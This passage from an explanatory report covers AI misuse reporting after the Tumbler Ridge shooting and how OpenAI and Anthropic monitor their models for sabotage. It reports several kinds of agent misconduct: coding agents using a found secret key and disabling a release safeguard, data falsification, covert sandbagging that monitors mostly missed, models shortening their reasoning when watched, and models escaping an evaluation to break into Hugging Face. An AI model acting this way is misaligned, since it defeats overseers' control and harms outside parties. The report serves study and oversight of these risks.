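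That criticism also applies to the five cases, but much of what Anthropic disclosed is unflattering. It reported that the operator returned within days, that Claude wrote code for the operator, and that Opus 5 completed the grant application in an hour. A company that only wanted to promote its safeguards would have had good reason to omit these details. Including them makes the account more believable, but doesn't replace an independent check.

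Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He was more worried that both steps were voluntary, since no US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks. A government reviewer with access to the conversations could also check Anthropic's account of these cases without making the scientists' names public.

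## When a flagged user is reported to the police, other companies or regulators

Greenblatt's plan for catching weapon builders relies on referring them to the FBI, but a developer can often ban a user without reporting them to anyone. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, over conversations about violence. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided not to. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself.

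### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites the Journal's reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

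O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. OpenAI's rule required both. A violent scenario with no date, place or named target could easily fail that test, and novelists and frightened teenagers write such scenarios too.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed a second account. The company found that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then reported it to the police. An identity check like the one Greenblatt proposed would have made the two accounts much easier to connect.

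Some of the conversations were worse than the public knew in February. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles from the autumn, based partly on unnamed sources. They reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get round its safeguards. If these reports are accurate, the model's refusals also failed, and there was a missed chance to intervene besides calling the police.

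The public may soon be able to check this by reading the conversations. Survivors, witnesses and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California, and OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, fought there to keep the conversations secret. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the material on weapons and explosives.

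### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting and complained that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

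The most important change was to the rule for telling the police. OpenAI now accepts that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary said only that the work on these criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have loosened them before the shooting. If it did, applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned might have led to a report in time. O'Leary did not mention any such review, but it would be an easy precaution whenever a company lowers its threshold for reporting users, provided it still has the conversations.

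According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company now notifies the police when its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is close to that of the old standard, so the real change is in what reviewers accept as evidence that harm is imminent, which outsiders can't see.

OpenAI has also added responses less severe than calling the police. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) explains. In October, it said ChatGPT would also be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on hurting others, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary account pause. A parent may know whether a child is writing a story or has access to a gun, which a reviewer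 at OpenAI usually doesn't know. Parents don't receive the alert if their teenager's account isn't linked to theirs.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the province had asked for a requirement to report violent content to the police, but the bill lacked one (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

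### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose a company's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and 20 of them belong to people who will later attack someone. These numbers are hypothetical. The company could follow a strict rule and report only imminent, specific plans, or a looser one and report any serious sign that a user might become violent.

| Rule | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Attackers missed |
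|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 95 | 15 |
| Looser | 14 | 1,986 | 6 |

The looser rule finds nine more attackers but also produces 1,891 more reports about people who were never going to attack anyone. If the police spend five hours checking each report, the extra reports take 9,500 hours, or a little over 1,000 hours for each additional attacker.

That would be worth it to prevent a mass shooting, but a report doesn't always prevent an attack. If the police stopped one in ten of the attackers they heard about, the looser rule would prevent about one more attack a year. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and the guns in the home, as CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* points out. A report from OpenAI might have led them to act on what they knew, or it might have changed nothing.

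People may also stop being frank with a chatbot if they think their conversations could be reported to the police. In the example, about 64% of attackers would have to stop revealing themselves before the looser rule found fewer of them than the strict one. So this effect is a fairly weak argument against the looser rule if finding attackers is all that matters. Harmless people with violent thoughts lose more, because they might otherwise have talked about those thoughts and been directed to a helpline.

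The looser rule could also work much worse than the example suggests. If it caught only seven attackers for the same 2,000 reports, catching each additional attacker would take about 4,750 hours of police time. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which scenario is more realistic.

### Whether the law should require a report

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said it "looks like" OpenAI had a chance to prevent the killings, and he supported a national threshold for reporting people who plot or threaten violence. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, agreed that a reporting rule should be considered. But she told The Canadian Press (2026) that it was "really hard to write this appropriately without all kinds of knock-on effects". She also thought a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the standard already in use.

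CIGI's article argues against a legal duty to report, because a company that could be punished for staying silent, but not for reporting too much, would send the police every ambiguous conversation. Officers would then have to find the context that the company lacked. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre at McGill University, objects that such a duty would make companies watch and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The centre would rather regulate how companies design chatbots and assess their risks, because a police report comes only when harm is already close.

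These objections apply more strongly to a vague duty to report than to a narrow one. US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, about 700 a day. That duty works at scale because the material is illegal, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next. Threats of violence have no equally clear marker. A law could still require a report when a user names a victim and describes steps already taken, but such a law might well not have covered Van Rootselaar's case.

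The bereaved and injured also want to find out what happened. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI would not give the shooter's conversations to the province. OpenAI has also gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents for an investigation into the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In California, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the conversations sealed. Corley noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest and that its government opposed the secrecy.

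### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. That is around one per million users or fewer for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the company either still sets a fairly high bar for referrals or finds few cases. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Readers therefore can't tell how much the new criteria increased reporting, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

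One of the two cases OpenAI linked to as examples of success is in dispute. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The police held the man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

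If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators were missing half the conversation. A violent message can mean something different if the chatbot had just invited the user to continue a story. The replies would also show whether the model had encouraged the user, which gives a company a reason to leave them out. Requiring every referral to include the whole exchange would solve both problems with little extra work.

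OpenAI plans to update its promised Community Safety Report every six months, but has not committed to including referral counts by country or outcomes. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat. OpenAI would need to get this information from the police, who may be unable to discuss an open investigation.

### What privacy law allows

Canada's federal privacy law generally requires consent before a company discloses personal information, but it has exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life and for telling the authorities about a crime someone is about to commit. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services can reveal about their users' messages, but it lets them tell the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. Corley found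 that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

So privacy law did not prevent OpenAI from reporting a clear and urgent threat. The emergency exceptions apply less clearly to vague concerns, which gives a cautious company a legal reason to wait for signs of imminent violence. A government that wants earlier reports could widen these exceptions without making reporting compulsory.

Regulators are also pressing OpenAI to handle personal data more carefully. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that the company had broken Canadian privacy laws, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. A company could meet both demands by collecting less data overall and still reporting the few cases that look dangerous.

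### What companies tell one another

A banned user can move to another company's model, so warning competitors may do more than a ban alone. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that finds a new jailbreak can tell the others how it works, and they can add it to their classifiers' training data before anyone tries it on their models.

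Unlike most information about methods, a warning about a particular user identifies someone. If the warning is wrong, an innocent person could lose access to every major model at once. Companies have nevertheless shared such warnings in serious cases. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly closed the accounts of state-backed hackers in 2024, and Anthropic alerted other AI companies to the platform behind the chikungunya research. Since 2023, technology companies have also exchanged signals about the accounts of child abuse offenders through a standing arrangement called Lantern. No equally established arrangement exists for people who seem to be planning violence or building weapons with AI.

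Canadian privacy law lets one company tell another about a user without the user's consent if this is reasonable for investigating a crime or a broken agreement and asking for consent would compromise the investigation. European law is stricter. A company needs a legal basis such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's interests. It can share only what is necessary, and it faces extra limits on handling data about criminal offences. Under these rules, it is usually easy to justify sending a competitor a technical description of an attack, but not sharing a blacklist of suspects.

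Antitrust law also allows a good deal of sharing. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because they are technical and don't usually reveal prices or business plans. The same reasoning seems to apply to warnings about jailbreaks. The risk rises if competitors agree on how to respond. For instance, if they promise to ban anyone whom one of them has banned, that could look like a joint refusal to serve a customer. Each company should therefore review the evidence and decide for itself, which would also protect wrongly flagged users.

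Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, which are both covered by the Forum's agreement.

### When developers must tell a regulator

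As of December 2026, California and the European Union require incidents to be reported. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Which incidents | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
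| EU code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or rights, major infrastructure disruption, serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely the same as California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious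 injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law treats misuse and the model's own conduct differently. Help with a biological weapon is reportable only once catastrophic harm has occurred. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring is reportable before anyone is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California would therefore not have required a report on any of Anthropic's five biology cases, in which nobody is known to have been harmed. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

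The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the voluntary code of practice, companies that sign have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Cybersecurity breaches include both cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights, so the code covers the model's own conduct as well as misuse.

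The EU's threshold is much lower than California's. A single death can be enough if a model led to it, even indirectly. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge might therefore qualify if it happened in Europe and investigators found that a chatbot had contributed. But the company would report the death to a regulator that oversees AI models, months after a call to the police might have helped.

The closest thing to a duty to warn is in a different European law, the Digital Services Act. Services that host users' content must promptly tell the authorities if they learn of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely to happen. They must do so even without evidence of an imminent or fully specified plan, so the rule could have covered an account like Van Rootselaar's. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted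 content.

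## Monitoring the model's own conduct: sabotage safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

The reporting rules in California and the EU cover some harm that a model causes by itself, but a company can report only the harm it notices. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore monitor their own models for sabotage as well as users for misuse. Both companies still rely more on training models to behave well than on detecting bad behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to trace an attack on another company to its own models.

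### Why the concern centres on agents inside the company

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, defines sabotage risk as the "risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The definition excludes harm that people use a model to cause. It also excludes everyday faults, such as inventing facts or flattering the user, which call for different tests and safeguards. Sabotage is one possible result of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

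Anthropic considered eight ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. Six could begin inside the company. A model could deliberately do poor safety research across many tasks, or sabotage one important project. It could hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or tamper with the data used to train its successor. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep an unauthorised copy running on the company's own. In the other two, a model could sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government.

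Agents at an AI company write code, run experiments and help train new models, so their ordinary work may already give them the access they would need for sabotage. If an agent sabotaged a new model it was helping to train, the effects could reach everyone who later used that model. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from its own use.

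### How OpenAI reviews its coding agents

OpenAI's employees use Codex, the company's coding agent, for much the same work. OpenAI first monitored their conversations with Codex and many of the training runs for its strongest models. For GPT-6 Astra, it extended the monitoring to every task in which the model uses tools, including training runs and evaluations.

The monitor is a language model. It examines the instructions, the agent's actions and their results, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It assigns any misconduct to one of 11 categories and grades its severity from 0 to 4.

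Most misconduct is minor, such as falsely claiming that a task succeeded. Level 3 is for behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting stored data without approval, switching off a monitoring system or uploading private code to an unapproved service. Level 4 is for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered Level 4.

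The system also gives each problem a priority. It pages the security team about the most urgent problems, and staff can stop the task. The others go into a slower queue. CyberScoop reports that, under rules OpenAI adopted after the July incident, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

OpenAI also added checks before the monitoring starts. Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before employees could use it, and OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. At launch, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all customer tasks in which Astra uses tools, even though this takes considerable computing power.

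### 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks

To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with Codex. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. The monitor then graded what Astra and Sol did.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
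|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a level 4 flag. In one of Astra's serious cases, an employee had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a running service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, an employee wanted an urgent update, so Astra changed a safeguard that prevented the release of unreviewed code.

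Astra's actions in both cases were aimed at finishing the task, and OpenAI attributes most of the misconduct to this kind of overeagerness. That is very different from a secret plan to undermine the company, but an agent that bypasses safeguards to complete a task can still do serious damage. At Astra's rate, a company running 100,000 such tasks a day would see about 63 serious flags daily. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

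The improvement could be smaller than it looks if the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for serious misconduct were less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less revealing, so weaker detection could explain part of the difference.

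Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned that it might be in a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags. That is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The models also produced only the final turn of each conversation, so the simulation could miss misconduct that develops over a long session.

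Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, also found an improvement. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41–51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra did, it mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

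The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to. However, in simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to two of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

### What OpenAI's monitors can miss

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's reasoning is shorter and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave the models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length samples and Sol in 16.1%. A model with this ability could in principle leave incriminating content out of its reasoning.

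In a test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out secret sabotage in a reconstruction of the company's systems, and Astra sometimes succeeded without triggering the alert that pages the security team. A specialised monitor that could read the full record caught nearly every attempt, but OpenAI had built it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. A monitor that runs on all of a company's work has to be more selective, so it will miss more.

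The weakest results were for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag covertly on a set of programming tasks, and the first stage of the company's regular monitoring system flagged only 2.1% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Sandbagging is harder to detect than an obvious act such as deleting a database, because poor work looks much like an honest mistake. The gap is serious because Anthropic lists deliberately poor safety research among the main dangers.

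OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside text about something else, so sabotage that requires a lot of written thought should still be visible. But Astra can do more than Sol without writing its thoughts down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty this way, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

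In most of these tests, OpenAI had told Astra to misbehave or hide something, so those tests measure what it could do rather than what it tends to do. More worryingly, when OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, though nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions still caught every successful attack.

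OpenAI regards good training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It has promised not to let monitoring worsen past an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is also studying monitors that read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's biology probes do.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

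Anthropic has published its reasoning in a series of reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk. The pilot was practice for meeting a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy to make such a case for more capable models.

The company had planned to make three independent arguments: the model could not carry out catastrophic sabotage, it would not want to, and staff would stop it if it tried. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explained why this did not work. Without monitoring, current models could already do considerable harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no lasting malicious intentions, but could not rule out rare situations in which a model departs from its usual character. No leading developer had all the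 monitoring systems needed to make the third argument compelling.

The pilot therefore combined a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each of nine routes to catastrophe was unlikely. The work took about six months, and much of it involved talking to hundreds of people about who would see a particular kind of misconduct, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. It also revealed practical weaknesses, including an untracked problem with file permissions that mattered for two or three of the routes.

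By February 2026, Anthropic had organised its argument about Opus 4.6 around four general claims:

- Its usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals.
- Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to plan and reason secretly makes ambitious sabotage very difficult while monitoring and security are in place.

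The first three concern the model's character and how well Anthropic can judge it. The second uses monitoring as a source of evidence, but only the fourth relies on it to prevent harm.

That was probably wise, because the monitoring was still incomplete. According to the newsletter Savvymonk, it covered at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code, flagged roughly 10,000 items a week, and had never been tested end to end. A monitor that checks a random 10% of prompts has a 10% chance of seeing a single act of sabotage, but about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of 20 acts. Partial monitoring is therefore much better at finding repeated harmful acts than at stopping a single one.

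### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, but said it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains how both can be true using Anthropic's comparison to a mountain guide, whose skill lets climbers reach more dangerous places. A more capable model may misbehave less often but do more harm when it does. Anthropic thought there was "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least the kinds of misconduct it had found.

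Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before making the model widely available as an agent inside the company. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute argues that developers should rely less on testing before deployment and more on gradual release and live monitoring. That is reasonable, because long tasks on a company network are hard to reproduce in a day of tests.

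In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The assessment focused on Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic had called this risk "sabotage" in its February *Risk Report* (2026).

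The August argument again depends more on the models' character than on monitoring. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If one did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It is more confident in its safeguards against misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in some situations.

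Some safeguards are automated monitors that review agents' work afterwards, including work during training and evaluations. Others can stop an action before it causes harm. These include isolating agents from other systems, reviewing code changes, protecting the model's weights and using classifiers that block dangerous commands. Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe from deliberately poor research in most of the scenarios it considered. OpenAI had difficulty detecting sandbagging, which is a reason to doubt Anthropic's expectation, although OpenAI tested a different model and different monitors.

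### What the outside reviewers disputed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and other material. METR and a separate team inside Anthropic accepted the pilot's estimate of the risk but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

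METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) reached a similar verdict on Opus 4.6, agreeing that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was unsure about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Models can often detect that a test scenario is artificial, so good behaviour there may not predict behaviour elsewhere. METR also pointed to minor misconduct that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that there could be more. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* noted that Anthropic's own tests had found problems too, including some help with chemical weapons development.

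METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a small survey of employees, which METR thought could miss worrying new abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the use of a survey in another part of Anthropic's February risk report, because such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. Anthropic could make a better argument by predicting which long tasks a model will fail at, so that others could test the prediction.

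METR accepted the conclusion more readily than the reasoning. It also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but a developer can get it only after release.

The reviewers' access has varied. In March, METR read the unredacted report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

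Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Extensive access can lead to sharper disagreement. METR examined a large amount of non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI speeding up AI research rather than sabotage. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

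### How long OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to the test, so they were cheating rather than trying to undermine OpenAI. But OpenAI needed to be able to notice and stop its agents, just as it would if they were attempting sabotage. OpenAI later published a detailed account.

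| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Another alert led OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face |
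| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected them to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack first and ended it two days later. The ten days in the headline run to OpenAI's public disclosure, which came a day after it told Hugging Face privately. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI took only about a day to find the connection, partly because the stolen credentials it discovered matched those in Hugging Face's investigation.

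The delay was in recognising that there was something to investigate. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the discovery in July. OpenAI's tools had detected suspicious activity, but nobody connected the separate signs in time. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both drew attention to these missed chances.

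To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products, leaving some of its most capable agents with fewer safeguards than its customers' agents had. It later ran one of these safeguards, a second model that reviews risky actions, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the risky actions. In another test, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems more than 100-fold.

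After tracing the attack, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and cut off most of the test systems' network access. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July it found another copy running. It has since restricted network access in its tests, expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and begun to centralise its incident response.

Centralising the response may help more than the 30-minute alerts. In June, staff investigated the alert and decided that the evaluation could continue, so a faster alert might not have changed the outcome. A team that also knew about the May observation would have had a much better reason to stop the evaluation. Automatic pauses would help only if staff could not close a case just by judging it harmless.

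METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis of the incident. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the earlier warnings or the later investigation, so the public still depends on OpenAI's account of its response. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggested that Congress ask what rules OpenAI had for telling its leaders and the affected companies about such incidents, and whether it followed them.

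### Four incidents that Anthropic found afterwards

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases that developers noticed late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

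Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of past evaluations, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a group of records, and in August the company found a fourth case among them. It then searched about 481 million records, months after some of the harm had occurred. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the four known cases and no others as serious.

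The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody had discovered it by March, when the model's weeks of public use without a major incident reassured METR. The case happened in a test rather than in public use, so it does not overturn METR's verdict. But a clean record is reassuring only if the developer would have noticed an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover this one.

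## How safeguards against weapons misuse and against AI sabotage compare

Safeguards against weapons misuse and against AI sabotage share much of their technology, but some that work well against one are almost useless against the other. A developer that catches someone trying to build a weapon with its model can close the account and keep serving everyone else, but if it catches the model itself committing sabotage, it has to decide what to do about every copy in use.

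| | Weapons misuse | Sabotage by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A person outside the company | The model, often working inside the company |
| Definition of the harm | Fairly narrow, by subject | Broad, and dependent on context |
| Real examples | Many jailbreaks and suspicious users, few known weapon builders | Some serious misconduct, no known plan to cause a catastrophe |
| Harmful steps needed | Probably dozens to thousands of answers | Anything from a few acts to a great many |
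| Innocent activity that looks similar | Legitimate biology and chemistry | Bugs, poor work and overeagerness |
| What one detection allows | A ban on one user, who may return | Correction or withdrawal of every copy the developer runs |

### An outsider and an insider

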